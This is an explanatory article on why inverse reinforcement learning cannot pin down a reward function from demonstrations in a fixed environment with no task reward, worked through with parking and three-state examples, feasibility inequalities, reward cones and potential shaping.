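# The identifiability problem in inverse reinforcement learning with a fixed environment and no task reward

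## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and what is held fixed?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. It reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program receives a reward function (a number for every situation, higher for better ones) and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, points out that it is much less clear what to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In IRL, someone who already does the task well demonstrates it, and the learner, which may be a program or a scientist, looks for the reward function behind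 the demonstration.

Many reward functions are consistent with an agent's behaviour in a single fixed environment, and observing the agent for longer does not narrow them down. Stating this precisely requires a few definitions.

### Environments, policies and values

The usual model of a person acting over time is the Markov decision process, which has two parts. One is the environment E. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting distribution μ over the states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for where action a leads from state s, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step that it comes later. The other part is a reward function Y, which gives a number Y(s) to each state. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the person got there.)

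Most of what follows can use one small example, in which a driver wants to park. The four states are the street where the driver starts, a side lane, a roomy bay at the end of the lane, and a tight bay on the street, where a parked car blocks in the cars next to it. From the street, the driver can pull into the tight bay or turn into the lane. The lane leads to the roomy bay one step later, and a parked car stays parked. Let γ = 0.9. The driver's reward is 1 for every step in the roomy bay, 0.5 for every step in the tight bay, and 0 elsewhere.

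A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. Only the street offers a real choice here, so there are two policies to compare, "take the lane" and "take the tight bay". Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy from a state s as

V^π(s) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of [Y(s₁) + γY(s₂) + γ²Y(s₃) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

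The person receives each reward on arriving in a state. The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average, so a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Other papers start the sum at s₀ or leave out the factor, but neither change affects the arguments here.

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for a person who takes action a first and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [(1 − γ)Y(s′) + γV^π(s′)], summed over the next states s′.

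A policy is optimal if in every state it picks an action whose Q is at least as high as that of any alternative. For the driver in the street, the lane has Q = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the tight bay has Q = 0.5, so the optimal choice is the lane.

The last definition matters most for the inverse problem. The occupancy of a state is the discounted share of time that a policy spends there:

η^π(s) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of [1(s₁ = s) + γ1(s₂ = s) + γ²1(s₃ = s) + …],

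where 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The shares add up to 1 over all states, because (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1. A driver who takes the lane has an occupancy of 0.1 in the lane and 0.9 in the roomy bay. A driver who takes the tight bay has an occupancy of 1 there.

Now write the reward at time t as a sum over states, Y(s_t) = Σ Y(s) × 1(s_t = s), and put this into the definition of value. Y(s) does not depend on time, so it comes out in front of the sum over time, and what remains behind it is the occupancy. Averaged over the starting distribution, then,

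value of π = Σ Y(s) η^π(s) = Y · η^π,

the dot product of the reward vector and the occupancy vector. The environment and the policy settle η^π between them, without any mention of reward. Reward comes in only as a set of weights. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to picking, from the finite list of occupancy vectors that E makes possible, the one with the largest dot product with Y.

The same algebra works if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses features of highway driving, such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then the dot product of the unknown weights and the policy's discounted feature totals, and the weights take the place of Y.

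### The inverse problem

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe the classical problem as whether one can deduce the unknown reward function θ that makes a policy π optimal, given π and a known environment E. In the parking example, the learner knows the map, the discount factor and that the driver takes the lane, and tries to recover the reward values 1, 0.5 and 0.

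Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control policies could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, first for choices with immediate outcomes and then, in Sargent's 1978 work on labour demand, for choices that play out over time. By 1998 Russell had observed that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique answer.

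Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for the problem and named the difficulty degeneracy, "the existence of a large set of reward functions" that all make the observed policy optimal. People sometimes use the word only for one member of that set, the reward function that is zero everywhere, which understates the difficulty.

The classical statement of the problem fixes the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor, and assumes that the learner knows them all. It also assumes that the person knows them and acts optimally. Economists use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Neither rational expectations nor optimal action is obviously true of real people. Rawat and Rust describe the wider problem,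 in which the observer has to infer the discount factor, the reward and the beliefs together from behaviour. Without further restrictions, that problem has no unique solution either. A learner who already knows E has less to infer, and the ambiguity that remains is not due to ignorance of the environment.

Nor is it due to a shortage of data. The classical learner sees the complete policy, where a real one sees a finite record of states and actions. Cao and colleagues keep the two tasks apart. If every state turns up again and again in the record, the learner can count how often the person takes each action there, and the frequencies converge on the policy. What comes after that, getting from the policy to the reward, is a separate problem, and more counting does nothing for it. (Some states may never turn up, because the person never goes there. For this reason Amin and colleagues ask for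 less than the full policy: a demonstration in their set-up reveals only the occupancy vector.)

### Why want the reward at all?

If the aim were only to reproduce what the person does in E, the classical learner would already be finished, because it has the policy. Copying a policy directly is called imitation learning, and it doesn't require assuming that the person is maximising anything.

Knowing the reward is useful mostly when the environment changes. Suppose traffic builds up in the side lane, so that at each step a car there stays stuck with probability q. The occupancy of the roomy bay falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − q)/(1 − 0.9q), and the driver should switch to the tight bay once q exceeds 8/9, where the lane is worth just 0.5. Anyone who knows the reward can work this out, but someone who has only the old policy, "take the lane", will keep taking the lane.

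Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas wrote in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their conditions change, so a model fitted to the old rules fails just when a government changes policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone is little help in predicting the effect of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Showing that people would be better off also requires knowing their preferences, because a record of choices does not by itself measure welfare.

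Abbeel and Ng write that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their own results depend on this presupposition less than one might expect. Their algorithm finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert's in the same environment, though they acknowledge that it may never recover the expert's reward. Such a policy is enough when a machine only has to learn a single task in a single environment.

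Inferred rewards have large-scale practical uses. In the biggest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Sometimes the reward is itself the object of study. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse, and a marketer who wants to know what a website's visitors would value.

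### The person's reward and the task's reward

Most of what people do mixes standing concerns with the job in hand. Amin and colleagues describe someone who gets coffee, drives to work and talks to co-workers in the course of a day. Each task has its own goal, but the same person brings to all of them a concern for health, money, and moral and legal principles. They therefore split the reward in two:

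Y = θ + R.

The person's intrinsic reward θ is the same in every task and unknown to the learner. The task reward R is known and may differ from task to task. A task is a pair (E, R) of an environment and a task reward, and the person acts optimally for θ + R.

In their example, R rewards a self-driving car for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, which is easy to specify. θ represents good driving in general, including courtesy towards pedestrians and other vehicles, which is hard to specify. A car that maximised R alone might park successfully but box in the vehicles on either side.

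The reward in the parking example can be split this way. Let R be 1 in either bay and 0 elsewhere, and let θ be −0.5 in the tight bay and 0 elsewhere, so that R + θ is the driver's original reward. Under R alone, the tight bay has a value of 1 and the other bay 0.9, because the driver can park in the tight bay a step sooner, so the driver continues down the lane only because of θ.

In one version of Amin and colleagues' set-up, the learner has no control over which tasks arrive, and the analysis allows the sequence to be as unhelpful as possible. In general, the learner then has no guarantee of ever identifying θ. Amin and colleagues give the example of a sequence in which R is always zero and E never changes, which they say is essentially the classical setting, with its degeneracy.

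The remark states the condition exactly. With R = 0 the person acts on θ alone, and with E fixed they face the same choice every time, so apart from ties between equally good policies, every demonstration is the same. The learner can act well in such a sequence by copying the first demonstration, but it cannot recover θ. Both parts of the condition matter. Amin and Singh use no task reward and still learn a great deal about the person by altering the environment. A task reward that was nonzero but never changed would leave the learner equally unable to recover θ, since the person would still repeat the same demonstration.

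### Two different zeros

A zero task reward (R = 0) means that the task adds no goal and the person follows their own concerns, which may be strong. This differs from a zero reward function (θ = 0), which is the hypothesis that the person has no concerns. If both are zero, every policy has the same value, so every policy is optimal, including the one the learner observed. This point has become standard; for example, the 2026 paper *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* lists the all-zero reward among the explanations that make the problem ill-posed.

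Suppose the learner has watched the driver take the lane, and consider three candidates for θ. Each cell gives the value of the lane, then the value of the tight bay.

| Candidate for θ | With R = 0 | With R = 1 in either bay |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy: −0.5 in the tight bay, 0 elsewhere | 0 and −0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 |
| The zero reward function | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 1 |
| Dislike of being parked: −1 in either bay, 0 elsewhere | −0.9 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

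With no task reward, all three explanations fit the choice of the lane. The courteous driver prefers the lane, the indifferent driver has no reason to avoid it, and the driver who hates being parked takes it to delay parking by one step.

If we add the parking reward R, the zero reward function no longer fits, because someone with no concerns of their own would have taken the tight bay. But a dislike of being parked, θ = −R, now cancels R exactly, so the total reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. Amin and colleagues use the same cancellation in one of their proofs. In any single task, θ = −R fits whatever the person does, and when R = 0 it is the zero reward function.

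Amin and Singh show that, without a task reward, the zero reward function is consistent with the behaviour observed in any number of environments. They consider this a minor problem because researchers usually study people or mice that they already believe want something, so the learner can rule the zero function out. But when R = 0, ruling it out still does not distinguish a driver who is considerate of the neighbours from one who hates parking.

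## Why does one demonstration fit so many reward functions?

A learner who sees the driver take the lane can conclude that the lane is worth at least as much to the driver as the tight bay. This is true of both the courteous driver and the driver who hates being parked. In a larger environment, a policy implies many such comparisons, one for every action the person could have taken and didn't. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell combined them into a single matrix inequality that describes every reward function consistent with the policy.

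### The condition, step by step

Let R = 0, so the person acts on θ alone. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of moving from state s to each state when the person takes a. Row s of the matrix P_π is row s of P_a, where a is the action that π picks in s. θ and V^π are column vectors with one entry per state.

It helps to have a symbol for what a person gains by arriving in a state. Let

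W = (1 − γ)θ + γV^π,

which is the reward on arrival plus everything that follows under π. The definition of action value averages this quantity over the possible next states. The action values of a therefore form the column P_a W, and a person who keeps to π gets V^π = P_π W. Putting the expression for V^π into the definition of W gives

W = (1 − γ)θ + γP_π W, and so (I − γP_π)W = (1 − γ)θ,

where I is the identity matrix. To solve for W we need the inverse of I − γP_π, and it always exists. The sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + … converges because γ is below 1, and multiplying it by I − γP_π cancels every term except I. Hence

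W = (1 − γ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹θ.

Now compare actions. The policy π is optimal if no action a does better than π's own choice in any state, that is, if P_π W ≥ P_a W for every a. Substituting for W and dividing by the positive number 1 − γ leaves

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹θ ≥ 0 for every action a.

The sign ≥ applies to each entry separately, so there is one inequality for each state and action. For the action that the person takes in a given state, the inequality is just 0 ≥ 0.

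The rightmost term, θ, holds the rewards. The inverse matrix converts them into long-run totals. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after a person arrives in s and follows π, counting the arrival itself. The difference P_π − P_a compares where the person's own action leads with where a would lead. The whole product is, up to the factor 1 − γ, what the person would lose by taking a once and then returning to π. The policy is optimal exactly when that loss is never negative.

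If no single-step departure from π increases the value, a longer departure can't either. Suppose a plan departs from π during the first n steps and follows π afterwards. Undoing the last departure does not lower the plan's value, and neither does undoing each earlier one in turn, until the plan is π itself. A plan that departs forever differs from such a plan only after step n, and discounting makes the difference in value as small as we like for large enough n, so it can't do better than π either.

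Textbook versions of the proof usually give the reward in the present state instead of on arrival. Cevher (2020) starts from Q_a = θ + γP_a V^π in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robotics course lecture by Oh, also titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the reward of the present state is the same whichever action the person takes, so it cancels when the actions are compared. This leaves the inequality above multiplied by γ, so for any γ above 0 the same reward functions satisfy the inequality under both conventions.

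In Ng and Russell's own statement, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents it, the person takes the same action, a₁, in every state, so P_a₁ replaces P_π. This is no real restriction, because we can relabel the actions in each state so that the person's choice is always a₁.

### Left or right

Three states are enough to show the problem. The person starts in A, where "left" leads to B and "right" leads to C. B and C are absorbing states, so a person who enters either one never leaves. The discount factor is 0.9. In the demonstration, the person goes right.

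For this policy the inverse matrix (I − 0.9P_π)⁻¹ holds the following discounted numbers of visits.

| After arriving in | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the matrix by θ gives θ(A) + 9θ(C) for state A, 10θ(B) for B and 10θ(C) for C. In B and C, left and right do the same thing, so those rows of P_π − P_left contain only zeros. The row for A has −1 in the column for B and 1 in the column for C. The condition therefore comes down to 10θ(C) − 10θ(B) ≥ 0, or

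θ(C) ≥ θ(B).

θ(A) does not appear at all. Nobody can return to A, so under the arrival convention the person never collects θ(A). Under Cevher's convention they collect it once, before the choice has any effect, and it is the same amount either way. The learner could be wrong about θ(A) by any margin and still predict the person's behaviour here perfectly.

Suppose the true reward is 0.32 in A, 0 in B and 0.8 in C. Going right is then worth 0.8 and going left is worth 0. If the reward were instead 1 in A, 0 in B and 0.5 in C, going right would be worth 0.5 and going left would still be worth 0, so the person would still go right. The left-hand side of the condition is 8 for the true reward and 5 for the alternative, so both fit the demonstration.

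The two rewards represent different preferences. C is the best of the three states under the true reward, but under the rival A is the best, and twice as good as C. A change of units can't explain this difference, because it would keep the states in the same order. An environment where the person could choose between staying in A and moving to C would distinguish the two rewards, but the learner has only an environment that doesn't offer that choice.

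If each reward value lies between −1 and 1, the candidate reward functions fill a box with a volume of 8, and the demonstration rules out exactly half of it. Swapping θ(B) and θ(C) turns every reward function that fits the demonstration into one that doesn't, and vice versa, except for ties, which take up no volume.

Any choice between two policies leaves half the box of possible rewards, because changing the sign of every reward reverses the preference. With more policies, the shares can be very unequal. If A had a third action, "toss", that led to B or C with equal probability, tossing would be optimal only if the person didn't mind where they ended up. That requires θ(B) = θ(C), so the rewards that fit would form a flat slice of the box with no volume. Left and right would still fit half the box each. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning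 with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the volumes generally differ from one policy to another. How much a learner can rule out therefore depends on what the person wants as well as on the environment.

The driver's choice also yields a single inequality, though a less tidy one. In the street, the condition is

0.1θ(lane) + 0.9θ(roomy bay) ≥ θ(tight bay).

The weights on the left are the occupancies of the lane and the roomy bay. The learner finds out how a mixture of those two rewards compares with the reward for the tight bay. It can't tell from this which bay is better, because a driver who enjoys the lane enough would choose the lane and the roomy bay even if the roomy bay were a little worse than the tight one.

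### Why the solutions form a cone

An environment with n states and k actions has only kⁿ deterministic policies, but it has infinitely many possible reward functions, because the reward in each state can be any real number. At least one policy must therefore be optimal for infinitely many reward functions. The example has two policies to tell apart, so one demonstration gives at most one bit of information about the reward function, however finely the person's preferences vary.

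This overlap has a geometric explanation in terms of the occupancy vectors introduced earlier. An optimal policy is one whose vector reaches farthest in the direction of θ. The possible vectors in an environment, including those of policies that mix actions at random, form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit, as the normal cone at the observed vector, which contains every direction in which no other point of the polytope lies farther out. In a square, for example, the top right corner is the farthest point in every direction between due north and due east, a quarter of all directions. Knowing only that this corner is optimal is therefore not enough to identify which of those directions is the true one.

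(Starting from A, the two occupancy vectors in the example are (0, 1, 0) for left and (0, 0, 1) for right. Their difference, multiplied by θ, gives θ(C) − θ(B) again.)

A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. The cone in the example is half of all space. Its properties follow directly from the condition, because θ appears only as a factor on the right side and the left side is 0.

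If θ = 0, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the zero reward function always belongs to the set. Multiplying θ by a positive number scales both sides of each inequality equally, so doubling the true reward gives another solution, (0.64, 0, 1.6). A negative multiple would reverse every inequality, and a person with the reward (−0.32, 0, −0.8) would go left. Adding two solutions also gives a solution, since a sum of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. Together, addition and positive scaling imply that every point on the line between two solutions is a solution. For example, the point halfway between the true reward and the rival, (0.66, 0, 0.65), fits the demonstration even though it makes A and C almost equally good.

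Adding a constant c to every state's reward doesn't change whether the reward function fits. Each row of the inverse matrix sums to 1/(1 − γ), so the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every state's long-run total. Each row of P_π and P_a sums to 1, so each row of their difference sums to 0, and the constant cancels. In the example, (1.32, 1, 1.8) fits because (0.32, 0, 0.8) does. Amin and Singh describe the constant as background reward that the person gets no matter what they do.

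The set is therefore unbounded, and its volume is meaningful only once the set is restricted. Amin and Singh impose a minimum and maximum reward, which turns the cone into a polytope. Kim and colleagues, who assign rewards to state-action pairs, require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward function but still allows one that gives every pair the same positive reward, which also makes all behaviour equally good.

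The constraints are linear, so a computer can search the set efficiently. Ng and Russell used a linear programme to choose one reward function from it, but the choice requires a further criterion that the demonstration does not supply.

### Why watching again adds nothing

If the learner watches the same person in the same environment again, still with no task reward, the person follows the same π, ties aside, and the learner gets the same inequalities as before. Amin and Singh define the rewards that fit a series of experiments as the intersection of the sets that fit each experiment, so adding an identical result leaves the set unchanged. A learner that has seen a thousand demonstrations from A knows the same thing as one that has seen a single demonstration, namely that θ(C) ≥ θ(B).

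Ties are an exception. If θ(B) = θ(C), the person may go right on Monday and left on Tuesday. Together, the two demonstrations imply θ(C) ≥ θ(B) and θ(B) ≥ θ(C), so the learner can conclude that the rewards are equal. But an environment has only finitely many policies, so new demonstrations can add information in this way only finitely many times, and in the example none of them constrains θ(A).

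Weighing the explanations by probability doesn't help either. The true reward and the rival both imply that the person goes right with probability 1, so every record the learner could collect is equally probable under either. A learner who starts out thinking the true reward is twice as likely as the rival will still think so however much data they collect. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general argument that if two rewards produce the same policy, they produce the same distribution of data, so no estimation method that uses only those data can distinguish them. Kang writes about soft-optimal policies, under which people take every action sometimes but better actions more often. The argument requires only that the two policies be the same, so it also applies to strictly optimal people.

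A shortage of data is a different problem, because more records can fix it. Imagine an environment with ten states, where each record starts in a state chosen at random and shows the person's one decision there. The learner will need about 29 records on average to see all ten states. Until then, each new state may add inequalities and shrink the feasible set. After that, the set stops shrinking, but it is still a cone with infinitely many members. Cao and colleagues separate this remaining ambiguity from the problem of estimating the policy.

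Repeating a demonstration adds no new behaviour, but new behaviour can be informative even in the same environment. Kim and colleagues study several demonstrators who share one reward but differ in skill, where the learner is given an upper limit ε on how much value each demonstrator loses. Suppose a second, less skilled person goes left from A and loses at most ε by doing so. Then θ(C) − θ(B) ≤ ε. The expert's choice alone shows only that this difference is at least 0, so the two demonstrations together place it between 0 and ε.

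Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. They also prove that it strictly shrinks the set if ε is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If the new demonstrator repeats an earlier demonstration, that share is zero, so the condition can't hold. The method also requires the learner to know ε, a fact about the person's reward that the learner can't infer from the behaviour.

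### What the learner loses by seeing only trajectories

So far the learner has known the whole policy, including what the person would do in states they never enter. A trajectory, the sequence of states and actions the person goes through, reveals less. This makes no difference in the three-state example, because the person has no real choice in B, the state they avoid.

Suppose now that a person in B can either stay or move to a fourth state D, which is absorbing. The person still goes right from A, and would stay if they were in B. A learner who knows the full policy can infer θ(C) ≥ θ(B) from the choice in A and θ(B) ≥ θ(D) from the choice in B. These inequalities rank the three states and leave one-sixth of the box from −1 to 1.

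A learner who sees only trajectories sees A followed by C, C, C and so on. It has to allow for either action in B. Amin and Singh define the feasible set for this case as all rewards for which at least one complete policy that agrees with the trajectory is optimal. Here that means

θ(C) ≥ θ(B) and θ(C) ≥ 0.1θ(B) + 0.9θ(D).

C must be at least as good as going to B and staying there, and at least as good as passing through B on the way to D. The comparison between B and D is lost. These inequalities leave 35 per cent of the box, about twice what the full policy leaves.

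Under Lazzati and Metelli's general rule for people who act optimally, the feasible set consists of the rewards that make the person's actions optimal in the states they reach with nonzero probability. Decisions in other states impose no constraint. Watching for longer doesn't reveal those decisions, because a person who always goes right never enters B. To see them, the learner would have to change where the person starts or how the actions work, and either would change the environment.

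Real observers are usually in this situation, because the better someone is at avoiding bad states, the less an observer sees of how they would behave there. Yet the observer might particularly want to know which of two bad outcomes the person considers worse.

### Why zero survives

The cones also explain Amin and Singh's result that, without a task reward, the zero reward function fits the behaviour in any number of environments. Changing the environment changes the cone, but every cone contains zero, so the intersection of the cones does too.

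Repetition counts against the zero reward only if the learner knows how indifferent people choose. If they toss a coin, someone with no preferences would go right ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. But optimality doesn't determine how people break ties, so an indifferent person who always goes right out of habit is also acting optimally. Knowing that indifferent people toss coins would not help with the rival reward (1, 0, 0.5) either, because under that reward there is no tie to break.

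A person whose reward is zero may behave in any way, including exactly like someone who prefers C to B. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise everyone with zero reward would have to answer "zero" for both people, and would be wrong about the one with a preference. They therefore require a correct answer, up to the choice of units and an added constant, only for people whose reward differs between at least two states. For anyone else, the algorithm may return any reward.

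## Exactly which reward functions cannot be told apart?

The reward functions (0.32, 0, 0.8), (0.64, 0, 1.6) and (1, 0, 0.5) all fit a person who goes right from A. The first two differ only in their units, while the third describes someone with different preferences. Amin and Singh call a difference of units representational ambiguity. No behaviour in any environment could remove it, because it concerns only how one writes the reward function down. They call confusion between two people with different preferences experimental ambiguity. It arises because the given environment never offers a choice on which the two would disagree, although some other environment would.

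### Rewards that agree in every environment

Amin and Singh define two state rewards as behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant never changes the optimal policies, so it always gives an equivalent reward. Amin and Singh show that no other change always preserves the optimal policies.

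The proof puts each reward function in a standard form by subtracting the lowest reward from every state's reward, then dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest, so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. A constant reward becomes zero everywhere. The true reward (0.32, 0, 0.8) becomes (0.4, 0, 1), while the rival (1, 0, 0.5) is already in standard form. Two rewards are equivalent exactly when their standard forms are the same.

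If the forms differ, Amin and Singh construct an environment that separates the two rewards. The true reward and the rival disagree about the best state, so the environment only needs one action that leads to A from every state and another that leads to C. When two rewards agree on the best and worst states, the environment needs a gamble. For example, (0.4, 0, 1) and (0.7, 0, 1) differ only in the reward for A. If one action leads to A for certain and the other leads to B or C with equal probability, the gamble is worth 0.5 a step, so a person with the first reward gambles and a person with the second takes A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility uses the same sort of gamble, and their utilities are likewise fixed up to a shift and a positive scale.

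With three states, we can list every standard form that remains possible after the demonstration. Every standard form except zero has one state at 0, one at 1 and the third in between, which gives six line segments, one for each ranking of the states. Going right rules out the three segments where B ranks above C. Every point on the other three remains possible, so A can still be the best state, the worst, or anywhere between B and C.

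Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which a person always takes a shortest path to a square x. This behavior fits a large reward at x and none elsewhere. It also fits a large reward at x and a smaller one at another square, y, if the person chooses a path through y when several paths to x are equally short. The second explanation is plausible, since people often have a minor errand on the way to a major one. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one rebuilt maze, the person's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the person goes to y instead of x, which shows that they prefer y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

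Amin and Singh also classify the zero reward function as representational, because no experiment can rule it out. It does not fit the category well, since by their definition it is not equivalent to any reward function that involves a preference.

### Potential shaping

So far, the reward has depended only on the state where the person arrives. Many papers use a reward θ(s, a, s′) that depends on the whole transition, where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. This allows another change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour.

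Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this change because engineers often add rewards to guide a program while it learns, and the additions can backfire. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point (described in Klassen's 2016 slides on the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

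The remedy is to give each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Without discounting, riding away from the goal then subtracts exactly as much reward as riding towards it added, so a full circle adds nothing in total.

With discounting, the three-state example shows what happens. (It is easier here to drop the factor 1 − γ and work with discounted totals, as most of these papers do.) Let Φ(C) = 1 and let Φ be 0 in A and B, with γ = 0.9. The step from A into C gains 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Each later step in C changes by 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The total change for a person who goes right is

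0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

A person who enters C receives extra reward on arrival and a smaller penalty at every later step. The penalties cancel the extra reward, so the person's total doesn't change. Someone who goes left never enters C, so their total doesn't change either.

The same cancellation occurs for any Φ. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are

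[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The person's actions can't change this term because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and doesn't change how the actions compare. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal as well.

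According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping is the only term that can be added to a reward while preserving the optimal policies under arbitrary transition probabilities. Shaping therefore has the same role for transition rewards as adding a constant has for state rewards. It includes constants as a special case, because setting Φ = k everywhere adds −(1 − γ)k to the reward at every step.

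Shaping can also go undetected when a learner uses data other than demonstrations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider a learner who can find out a person's preference between any two lotteries over whole courses of action. Even this learner can't detect shaping if Φ is the same in all starting states.

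The guarantee holds only if the discount factor stays the same. For a person with γ = 0.95, the extra rewards computed above would change the total from going right by 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, so they would go left if they were otherwise indifferent. Amin and Singh's equivalence is stricter in this respect because it has to hold for every discount factor.

### The exact set for optimal behaviour

Shaping produces only some of the rewards that fit a demonstration in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them, assuming that the person takes each optimal action in a state at least some of the time, so any action the person never takes there is worse.

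To construct a reward θ′ that fits, first choose any number Ψ(s) for each state. Then choose the rewards so that, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [θ′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), summed over the next states s′,

with equality if the person takes a in s, and strict inequality if they don't.

The construction works because it makes Ψ(s) the maximum of the left side over actions in each state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the largest discounted total reward obtainable from each state. Ψ is therefore the optimal value function under θ′, and the actions that attain the maximum are the optimal ones. The set also includes every reward with the same optimal actions as the true one, because that reward's own optimal value function can serve as Ψ.

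The freedom to choose Ψ leads to some strange explanations. In the three-state example, let Ψ(A) = 5, Ψ(B) = 20 and Ψ(C) = −10, so C is by far the worst state to be in. Both actions in B stay in B, so the reward for each step there must be 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. The reward for each step in C must be −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. The reward for going right from A must be 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and the reward for going left must be less than 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −13, say −20. A person with this reward function gains from every step in B and loses from every step in C, but still goes to C because the reward is 14 for going right and −20 for going left.

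The table compares this reward with three others that fit the demonstration.

| Reward function | Step left, A to B | Step right, A to C | Each step in B | Each step in C | Total for left | Total for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Shaped with Φ(C) = 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 8 |
| Penalty for going left | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Gain in B, loss in C | −20 | 14 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 5 |

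Shaping the true reward gives the penalty in the third row. Klassen points out that if Φ is the optimal value function, the optimal value after shaping is zero everywhere. Here, Φ(A) = 8, Φ(B) = 0 and Φ(C) = 8. All the person's liking for C then becomes a single penalty of 8 for going left.

Any reward that fits has a similar breakdown. The average reward for taking action a in state s equals

Ψ(s) − γ × (the average of Ψ over the next states) − a penalty,

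where the penalty is zero for optimal actions and positive for the others. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this formula for decision problems with a fixed number of steps. There the penalties of untaken actions may also be zero, since the paper doesn't assume that the person shows every optimal action. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if they are all strictly positive, the observed policy is the only optimal one.

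Changing Ψ while keeping the penalties fixed has the same effect on average rewards as potential shaping. Only the penalties affect behaviour, and the demonstration shows which of them are zero but not how large the others are.

In an environment with ten states and four actions, a reward that depends on the state and the action has 40 values to find. If exactly one action is optimal in each state, the construction has ten free values and 30 free penalties, also 40 in total, so the feasible set has as many dimensions as the space of all possible rewards. The demonstration excludes large regions of that space but doesn't fix any quantity. Only a tie does, because if a second action is also optimal in some state, its penalty must be zero, and the set loses one dimension.

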